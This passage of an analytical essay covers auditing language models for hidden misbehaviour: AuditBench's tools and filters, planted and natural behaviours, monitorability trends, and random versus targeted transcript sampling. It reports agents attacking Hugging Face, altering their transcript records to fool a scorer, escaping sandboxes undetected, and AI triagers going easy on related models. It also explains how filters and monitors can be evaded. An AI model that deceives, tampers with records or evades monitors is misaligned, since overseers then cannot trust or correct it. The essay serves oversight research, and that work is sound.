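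Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on conversations confessed to their planted behaviours on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on 51%. They wanted models that would hide their flaws, so they added one of two kinds of training against confession. Supervised fine-tuning used replies with the confession edited out. KTO, a method that learns from good and bad examples, also used the original confessions as bad examples, and it produced more secretive models. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training gave 56 models.

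The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the guesses correct. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per target model.

The success rate is generous because the agent gets ten guesses. A successful run can contain nine wrong ones, and someone auditing a real model would have to check all ten. Sixteen runs also can't establish that a tool never works on a given model. If the agent fails all sixteen, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

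### What the tools discard

Several tools filter their output before the agent reads it. The SAE tool runs the target on 50 fixed prompts and finds the 50 most active features on each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discards features it classifies as syntax or other low-level patterns and scores whether the remaining features on each token share a theme. The tool drops every token that scores below 0.4.

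Sheshadri and colleagues added filters like this because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent. They reason that a token with unrelated features probably reflects noise. But the features can also be unrelated because the model is doing several things at once. If it is filling in a form, checking a date and hiding something from the user, the features may share no theme, and the filter would drop all of them, including the one for concealment.

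Using fixed prompts also discards information. The prompts are general questions meant to draw out a hidden behaviour, and the agent can't request features for a prompt it writes itself. If a behaviour appears only in a particular setting, the activations on the fixed prompts may show no trace of it.

Another tool uses the logit lens, which reads an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one and lists the words the model would then predict. The tool keeps only tokens where this early prediction differs greatly from the final one. The agent therefore never sees tokens where the middle layer already gives nearly the same prediction as the last.

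Another tool uses Petri, an automated auditor that turns a short instruction into a conversation with the target. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 standard instructions three times each, producing about 318 transcripts per model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each transcript for how concerning and how bizarre the target's behaviour was, and the tool kept the 50 with the highest combined scores. The agent could read summaries of these 50 and open the full transcripts.

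This rule keeps about 16% of the transcripts and favours alarming or odd ones. A model that slightly promotes itself in every summary it writes is neither alarming nor odd. The conversations were also a narrow sample, because the standard instructions mostly set up high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving Petri different resources, such as a codebase, can also change what it elicits.

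### Which tools helped

Some tools change how the agent gets text from the target. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's reply. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside any chat. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results.

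| Agent's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The scaffolded tools did best, and they neither rank nor filter their results. Most of their gain came from models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 87% of runs on document-trained models with supervised secrecy training and in 83% on those with KTO, but it averaged only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A document-trained model was trained to write about its own behaviour, so a tool that has it continue plain text works particularly well on it.

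Five tools used the target's internals: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and two kinds of steering (adding a vector to the activations to change the replies). On document-trained models with supervised secrecy training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, they made almost no difference. On models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

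SAEs helped little overall on any kind of model, but they made a large difference in one case. The chat-only agent found a document-trained model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, while the agent with the SAE tool found it in 8. The tool showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until it found the bias.

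This case is weaker evidence for the coherence filter than it looks. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 by testing it on 12 of the models, including this one. Chance alone could also produce a few large differences among the 672 pairings of an extra tool with a model. The signal was probably real, since activation oracles helped the agent find the same bias in 14 of 16 runs. Two of the scaffolded tools, which don't use the internals, also helped it find the bias in 15 runs each.

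The Petri summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, the agent found a habit of deferring to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs without them. For a model that withholds information when users might harm animals, the agent found the behaviour in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without them.

Because of such differences between behaviours, the averages poorly predict what repeated audits would find. If every behaviour had a 35.5% chance of discovery in each run, five independent audits would find 89% of them. But the chat-only agent found the animal-welfare behaviour nearly every time and the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers only rarely, presumably because the agent seldom claimed to be one of those researchers. No tool that used the model's internals helped find the favouritism. Scaffolded user sampling revealed it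 in 15 of 16 runs on one model with supervised secrecy training and 14 of 16 on the other, because both models produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic when made to write the user's part.

### From evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without the agent. In one test, an AI judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether the output was strong evidence for it. Some tools produced good evidence by this standard but didn't help the agent, and the researchers give three reasons for this.

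Agents often made little use of good tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Agents with prefilling often started the target's response with words it would probably have written anyway.

Misleading output also drew agents away from better lines of questioning. Honesty steering often made targets admit to misalignment they didn't have, and agents then investigated the false confessions. On document-trained models with supervised secrecy training, this left agents using honesty steering 11 percentage points behind the chat-only agent.

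Agents had trouble reaching the right hypothesis even with good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE tool showed features for the input and output formats of programming-contest problems, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The Petri summaries of another model plainly described enthusiasm that grew over the conversation, but agents misread this as flattery. The judge had an easier job because it already knew the answer, which made the clues much easier to recognise.

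### How summaries crowd out questions

Extra information can make an agent miss something because it changes what the agent does next, whereas an extra condition on a trigger menu can't make another condition miss an event unless it uses up capacity. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as chat-only agents did. Half of the agents that read the summaries used those questions to test ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, which chat-only agents almost never raised.

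A simple model shows how much fewer questions could matter. If each of n questions has an independent chance p of revealing the behaviour, then

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent asks a third as many questions, its chance of missing the behaviour becomes the cube root of what it was. The chat-only agent missed the animal-welfare behaviour in 4 of 64 runs, or 6%. The cube root of that is 40%, so an agent asking a third as many questions should succeed in about 39 of 64 runs. The agent with the summaries succeeded in 37. Asking fewer questions could therefore account for nearly all of the loss, even if the summaries contained nothing misleading.

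The same calculation for deference to users predicts only 6 successes in 64 runs. Agents succeeded in 41, so the summaries must have supplied most of the evidence. These figures are rough because real questions are neither independent nor equally good, and the reduction to a third is an average over many models.

One remedy would be to run two agents, one with the summaries and one without, and combine their guesses. If their successes were independent, at least one would find the deference 74% of the time and the animal-welfare behaviour 97% of the time. Two chat-only agents would find the deference only 46% of the time. Running a second agent would require another audit and double the number of guesses to check.

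Summaries can also lose evidence that an agent has already found. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, with scores and an overall report, but the report and the average scores exposed only one saboteur.

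The scores and summaries of individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage. The evidence disappeared when the auditor combined these results, because all five models also misbehaved in many minor ways. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts scored 10 for misconduct and the rest averaged 2, the overall average would be only 2.08. A human researcher read some of the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour, and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

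Selecting the worst-looking transcripts worked well here because sabotage looks concerning, unlike many of AuditBench's behaviours.

### How the planting affects the score

An efficiency measured on planted behaviours applies to natural ones only if the tools respond to both in the same way. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a strong reason for doubt. They ran models before and after narrow training, meaning further training on a single topic, and calculated

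trace = average of (activation after training − activation before)

at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Adding the trace to a model's activations made it write text much like its training data. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, answered an unrelated prompt with a method for making a cake.

An agent that could read these traces and ask the model five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent without the traces did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about baking can do slightly better by representing baking all the time.

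AuditBench's tools don't compare a model with an earlier version of it, but Sheshadri and colleagues accept that narrow training may still have made their models easier to audit. Narrow training may also help explain why tools that examine internals were more useful on document-trained models, though those models also differ from the rest in other ways.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, but sometimes weakened the planted belief as well. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found no such reliable effect. They built 61 model organisms with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two of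 eight comparisons, easier in two and about equally hard in four.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the quirk was planted. Activation oracles led it to the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk from another model's replies. The quirks appeared about as often in both groups, so their frequency can't explain the gap. These models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones might differ. But an efficiency measured on one kind of model organism may be badly wrong for another, just as a muon efficiency measured on muons from Z boson decays can be wrong for muons inside jets.

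Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published model organisms with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens became more useful for finding the planted rule, especially in the models whose abilities had recovered most. Model organisms can therefore make a tool look either worse or better than it is, and nobody knows which error is larger for a given benchmark.

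The first version of AuditBench also contained an accidental flaw. Some models trained with KTO didn't stop at the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this by searching 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. They traced it to faulty training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An investigator who reported the invented messages would have found a real fault, but the benchmark would have scored the guess as wrong. The same applies to any odd behaviours the models inherited from Llama.

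### Behaviour that was already there

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model a tool starts from already has a behaviour. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. The researchers train it on many versions of one starting model, each with a known planted behaviour. AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of runs with an adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. In the corrected version of AuditBench, scaffolded text completion alone reaches 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be small.

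When Shenoy and colleagues planted two AuditBench behaviours after training an adapter, the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of replies. When the starting model already had the behaviours, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Both tests used planted behaviours, but the drop suggests that such a tool partly detects changes from the starting model, so a natural flaw that was already there would be harder to detect.

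In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected responses and look for their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, saying a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. After Claude renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 attempts.

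The researchers then asked another agent to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. It could read the conversation and, in some conditions, also use activation oracles, SAEs or a natural language autoencoder (NLA). None of these tools helped, and on Gemma they changed the agent's chance of rating a true prediction above a false one by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points across the settings tested.

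Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted quirks are easier to detect because they add something out of place to the activations. If a model hiding a secret word represents "gold" during a conversation that never mentions gold, an auditor can spot it without knowing what to look for. The cause of Gemma's error, by contrast, was in the prompt. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour but seldom connected them. The NLA explicitly identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

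They also question how much NLAs add as a source of ideas. Anthropic's NLA had suggested that badly translated training data made Claude answer English prompts in other languages. Given only a description of the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 included this cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. So an auditor could probably have thought of it without looking inside the model, though the NLA may still have helped in choosing among the guesses.

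These results are a serious warning against applying AuditBench's success rates to natural behaviour, but the two studies measured different abilities. AuditBench's agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues' agent already knew the behaviour and the proposed cause and only had to judge whether they were connected. A tool could fail at that judgement and still be good at picking out which of a million transcripts deserve a closer look.

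The natural behaviours had also passed their own interestingness filter. Claude rated how unexpected each one was, and the researchers investigated only those that scored at least 3 out of 5 and occurred in at least 30% of responses to the same prompt. They excluded rarer behaviours because chance variation would have made the causes hard to establish. The study therefore can't show how well the tools work on misconduct that happens once in a thousand attempts, the kind an auditor is least likely to find without a filter.

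## When the filtered system can adapt to the filter

Raising a trigger threshold at CMS doesn't change the energy of the muons, so physicists can measure the trigger's efficiency on one day's collisions and use the result the next day, as long as the beams and the detector stay the same. A language model, however, can change in response to a filter. Its developer may train it on what the filter flagged, its training data may include published text about the filter, and the AI that sorts its transcripts may be a copy of it or a closely related model. Any of these can lower the filter's efficiency for misconduct, even if the model doesn't intend it.

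### Training on what the filter flags

Suppose a developer lowers the reward for every transcript a filter flags. The model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways the filter misses, and training rewards both equally. In a hypothetical example, the filter flags 90% of blatant episodes and 10% of subtle ones. Training removes 95% of the blatant episodes and leaves the subtle ones unchanged.

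| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant episodes | 800 | 40 |
| Subtle episodes | 200 | 200 |
| All episodes | 1,000 | 240 |
| Flagged episodes | 740 | 56 |
| Filter's efficiency | 74% | 23% |

Misconduct has fallen by 76%, but flags have fallen by 92%, so an auditor who still used the filter's old efficiency would estimate that 76 episodes remained instead of 240. The example assumes that subtle misconduct doesn't increase, though it might if it still earned a reward.

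Researchers have produced this effect in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) worked with a model organism whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors after it was trained against a monitor.

A simple precaution is never to train directly on monitoring signals. Anthropic followed this rule with Claude Mythos Preview's feature activations, though it still fixed some of the training problems they revealed. Such fixes also favor models whose flaws the filter misses, but much more weakly than penalizing every flagged transcript would. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a sound model, 40% produce a flaw that the filter detects and 10% produce one that it doesn't. A developer who discards every model with a detected flaw will release a flawed model about 17% of the time instead of 50%,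 but the filter won't detect any of the flaws that remain.

Developers can reduce this bias by fixing the causes of the behaviour they find. A bug had left Mythos Preview without a tool to delete files, so it emptied them instead. Restoring the tool would have removed the problem from every transcript of that task, including any the filter had missed. Penalising the feature for guilt would have taught the model to empty files without activating that feature.

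Some evidence suggests that keeping a signal out of training preserves it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of breaking into software, when about 1,200 of them began using an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that many agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, and METR suggests that the agents may therefore have learned not to worry about scorers reading it. METR also thinks it possible that the agents got this idea from the paper describing the benchmark.

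Even if developers follow the rule strictly, that won't keep a model readable, because ordinary training can make it harder to read. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies but expects that as models improve, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

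The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to identify more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results, gives some of the figures. Without writing out its work, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. In a weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to get out succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.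 AISI had turned the model's safeguards off for this test, and the figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The newest model AISI tested scored 32%, so monitorability isn't declining steadily.

An auditor can't conclude from a drop in a filter's efficiency that somebody trained against the filter. The drop matters just as much either way, but the remedy may differ.

The best reply to the whole argument is that developers can also train models to be easier to read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had urged developers to consider how their decisions affect this property. Bakker and Anwar go further by rewarding reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output:

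information = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H measures uncertainty, so reasoning scores well if reading it makes the output much easier to predict. The method uses no monitor and no labels, so the model can't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three model organisms tested, including the one trained against a monitor. In models with undamaged reasoning, it helped both monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. It may do less to reveal motives, because reasoning can predict an action very well without mentioning why the model chose it.

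### Learning about the filter from published text

Laboratories publish a lot about their filters. Anthropic's account of its Mythos Preview pipeline gives several of the concepts on the filter's list, the approximate depth of the layer it read and the percentile at which it flagged a transcript. Later models may well train on this text, and agents with web access can look it up during a task. A model could then behave differently when it expects a filter, even if nobody trained it on the filter's output.

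The ExploitGym agents adapted to a filter that OpenAI had never set up. They inferred from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained some altered records. All the alterations METR found were small tests, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. In the cases it saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never a human reader.

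Agents on the message board also shared their beliefs about the scorer with one another, so one agent's reading of a paper could influence hundreds of others, including agents that had not yet thought about the scorer.

Models also react to more general signs that someone is watching. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one AISI test, and OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was present.

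*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post on reading models' internals, describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it said it suspected a test. Researchers then suppressed directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, and for some directions the misconduct rate rose to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing random directions had no such effect. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even so, a filter calibrated on the original transcripts would have had no examples of misconduct to learn from.

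The main objection is that a model can know about a filter without being able to evade it. A model would have to control whatever the filter measures, and text is probably easier to control than activations. Recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but AISI found that they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its reasoning and completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

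For internals, Henry cites research in which a probe's recall fell to zero, but only when the researchers had access to the probe or control over the model's training. A deployed model normally has neither. Henry also argues that a model has to represent a concept to avoid it, which gives a probe something to detect, but he hasn't shown that his own probes work on agents that know about them.

Published text is therefore a more immediate problem for filters that read transcripts, while training is the greater risk for filters on activations. A pipeline like Anthropic's depends on both kinds of evidence if Claude reads the transcripts when deciding which flagged clusters to discard. Keeping the filter secret would help a little, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding its flaws. *Loss of Oversight* calls methods that examine internals a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough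 to make up for losses elsewhere.

### An AI that triages its own relatives

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. The two agents are often related. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that monitors have become the main form of oversight for agents used inside AI companies, and that these monitors are often built from developers' own internal models.

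Models with the same training may have the same blind spots. If a model treats a workaround as legitimate when carrying it out, a copy reviewing the transcript may do the same. The triage would then be worst at recognising the misconduct the model was most likely to commit. A copy might also deliberately protect the model it was reviewing, but shared judgement would be enough to cause the problem.

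METR's investigation of the ExploitGym agents is a useful case because the model that filtered the transcripts was related to the one that produced most of them. The main dataset held 1,196 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse them and select passages for people to read. Sol itself had produced 122 of the transcripts, and an unreleased OpenAI research model had produced the rest. Sol's reports ran to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could check only parts of them.

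METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one episode, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. METR had a second Sol agent review the episode. That agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either Sol agent had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

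This is good evidence that an AI triager can be too lenient, and that asking the same model again may not help. It is weaker evidence that the triager was lenient because it was related to the model it was judging. METR reports no comparison with another company's model on the same transcripts, so Sol might have been just as lenient toward an unrelated model. Sol also overlooked data and invented differences between datasets, which look more like careless errors than favoritism. METR got somewhat better results by changing its prompts.

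A weaker, unrelated model can be valuable as a second reader even when a relative of the audited model is the best single reader available. A developer could reasonably favour the relative, because its own newest model may analyse a difficult transcript much better than an older or weaker model from elsewhere, and METR considered its investigation infeasible in the available time without AI help. But suppose the developer's model detects 80% of misconduct. Adding a copy that misses the same episodes leaves the total at 80%, while adding an unrelated model that detects only half of all episodes, with independent errors, raises it to 90%. Neel Nanda, whom Henry quotes, makes the same argument for interpretability, which he says adds value as a safety measure "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated".

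Developers would need to test the assumption of independence, since models from different companies may learn from much of the same text. They could plant known misconduct in transcripts and count how often both models miss it. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check, among other things, whether monitors can be trusted.

### What random selection guarantees

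All these problems arise because a targeted filter's efficiency depends on what a transcript looks like, which the model can change. With random selection, the auditor sets the efficiency by giving every transcript the same chance f of selection, and nothing the model writes or represents can alter it. Physicists keep a zero-bias sample for the same reason.

If a behaviour occurs in k transcripts and the auditor selects each independently with probability f, then

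chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Transcripts with the behaviour | Chance at f = 0.1% | Chance at f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Random selection is therefore a good defence against repeated misbehaviour but a very poor one against a single disastrous act. If the sampled fraction f is 0.1%, the first misbehaving transcript to enter the sample would be, on average, the 1,000th the model produced. If a single instance could cause serious harm, the developer still needs a targeted filter to look for it.

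Even with access to f, the model can exploit it only by misbehaving less often. Anthropic tested whether models can deliberately act at a very low rate by asking three Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to take a harmless action in 1% of attempts. Without help finding a method, all three took it zero times in 4,000 attempts, when about 40 would have been correct. They did somewhat better with help, and newer models may be more capable.

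Rare behaviour is another reason to sample transcripts from real use as well as from tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 4,000 conversations has only a 4% chance of containing an example. Among 100 million real conversations there would be about 1,000 examples, but somebody would have to review a random sample of 100,000 conversations (0.1%) to have a 63% chance of encountering at least one.

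The formula counts transcripts, not individual acts, so if a model misbehaves 1,000 times in one long session and the auditor selects whole sessions, the chance of catching it is still 0.1%. The draw must also be unpredictable and cover everything the auditor wants to make claims about. An auditor who samples only a company's coding sessions can't catch misconduct in its customer chats, however random the draw.

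METR used random selection to check a targeted search. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts with a keyword search for agents that used the main message board. METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. If 5% of messages had come from missing agents, a sample of this size would have included at least one such message 99.4% of the time. But the sample couldn't cover messages agents exchanged elsewhere.

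Auditors who want to sample internals may also have to save them while the model is running. Recomputing an activation later requires access to the model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so METR could read its transcripts but couldn't run it.

The largest limitation is that the reviewer has to recognise misconduct in the sample. If the reviewer recognises each selected example with an independent probability r, the formula becomes

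chance of recognising at least one = 1 − (1 − f × r)ᵏ

With f at 0.1%, 1,000 examples and r at 50%, the chance falls from 63% to 39%. If r is zero, the chance is zero for any number of examples.

A reviewer still has to recognise misconduct in randomly selected transcripts, and this brings back the problems that random selection avoids. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so an AI will probably review most long transcripts. That AI may be related to the model that produced them. METR's Sol-based search for altered records missed several cases, including some by the agent that had started the message board. If developers penalise whatever a reviewer finds in the random sample, training will favour misconduct that reviewers don't recognise.

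These failures may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model's misconduct is a kind the reviewer always recognises, and a 50% chance that it is a kind the reviewer never recognises. With 1,000 examples, the chance of discovery is about 32%, and it can't rise above 50% even if the auditor selects every transcript.

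## Which trigger methods carry over to auditing model internals

Random sampling carries over from physics to auditing almost unchanged, because its efficiency depends only on how the auditor draws the sample. Other trigger methods depend on facts about colliders that have no counterpart in a language model.

| | Collider experiment | Audit of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcest resource | Capacity to process and store events | Hours of people who can judge a finding |
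| Lost for good | Events the trigger rejects | Activations, if nobody kept the weights and the text |
| Ordinary background | A tested theory of known particles | No theory, only comparison with other transcripts |
| Known for certain | Masses and decays of known particles | Flaws that researchers planted, and actions that logs recorded |

The Standard Model, the theory of known particles, describes ordinary collisions well enough for physicists to predict how many of them a selection should pass, though Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis note that it doesn't account for dark matter. Nobody can predict from theory how often a feature for deception should be active in honest coding work, so an auditor has to estimate the ordinary rate from other transcripts.

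Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes an estimate of this kind. During a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic examined the model's activations with the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The 11.6% figure would mean little without the control, and a different control could have produced a different gap.

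Auditors also have less to calibrate on, because they can be certain of what Mythos 5 uploaded but not of what it believed. When Anthropic published its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and regretted making such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, the copies attributed 79% of them to real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident.

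*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes writing each question about a model as a program to get firmer answers. One example program tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It gives a model 20 tasks with and without a label saying "safety eval", has another model grade the answers from 0 to 10, and reports sandbagging if the label lowers the average grade by more than 1.5 points. Anyone with access to the model can get the true result by running the program, but a positive result may not mean sandbagging, since the label could lower the grades for another reason.

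### Running the model again

An auditor can recover a dropped activation by rerunning the model on the same text. The imagined audit below has a million transcripts containing 2.8 billion tokens. Recomputing all their activations for a model the size of Qwen3.5-27B takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, at roughly two per weight per token. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take a little over four days. A person reading the transcripts at 250 words a minute would need about 70 years of full-time work. Larger models and long transcripts require more computation, but people's time is still much scarcer than computing time.

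Auditors can also change a transcript and see what the model does next, whereas physicists can't repeat a collision with one detail changed. In another incident, an internal research model at Anthropic broke into a third party's system but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic reran the model from that point, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. An auditor who read only the original transcript would have thought the model was more cautious than it was.

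These methods require the right version of the weights and an accurate transcript. METR lacked access to the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, and Henry points out that OpenAI said its own researchers also lacked access. He found no mention of activations in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. Some of the agents had also altered parts of their transcripts, and running a model on altered text does not reproduce the activations from the original run.

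At two bytes per number, the weights for each version of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 gigabytes, while all the activations for the million transcripts would take up about 1.8 petabytes. A developer could therefore save the weights many times during training and recompute activations when an auditor needs them, as long as it also keeps the transcripts where the model can't edit them.

### A million transcripts of different lengths

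Suppose 900,000 of the million transcripts have 1,000 tokens each, 90,000 have 10,000 and 10,000 have 100,000. A probe for concealment scores each transcript by its highest activation on any token. The filter flags 10,000 transcripts, an AI model removes 9,000 as harmless, and people read the remaining 1,000 and confirm 100 cases of misconduct. The auditor wants to know how many cases the other 999,000 transcripts contain.

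Before estimating that, the auditor should check how the filter treats long transcripts. If a threshold flags 1% of harmless transcripts at 1,000 tokens, and tokens are independent, it flags

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

at 10,000 tokens and 63% at 100,000. The auditor could set a stricter threshold to keep the total at 10,000, but short transcripts would still get too small a share. The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each length, as Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis do for jet energy.

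| Tokens | Transcripts | Flagged with one threshold | Flagged with a threshold for each length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900,000 | 3,440 | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 3,380 | 900 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,180 | 100 |

With one threshold, the filter flags fewer than 0.4% of short transcripts and nearly a third of the longest. It therefore tends to miss misconduct in short transcripts, because the long ones push the threshold up. Separate thresholds for different lengths correct this and take almost no extra human time. They also cut the average length of a flagged transcript from about 35,500 tokens to 2,800.

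Real tokens aren't independent, so the auditor would estimate each threshold from the scores of transcripts of similar length. The estimates needn't be perfect. Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis argue that any step towards a more uniform rate helps the signals that a single threshold neglects.

A uniform rate can still be the wrong choice. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in its run. If long sessions are more dangerous, an auditor may not want to discard 99% of them. Flagging 10% of the longest transcripts would add 900 to the list, which would then contain about 9% more transcripts but more than four times as many tokens.

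### Reading what the filter dropped

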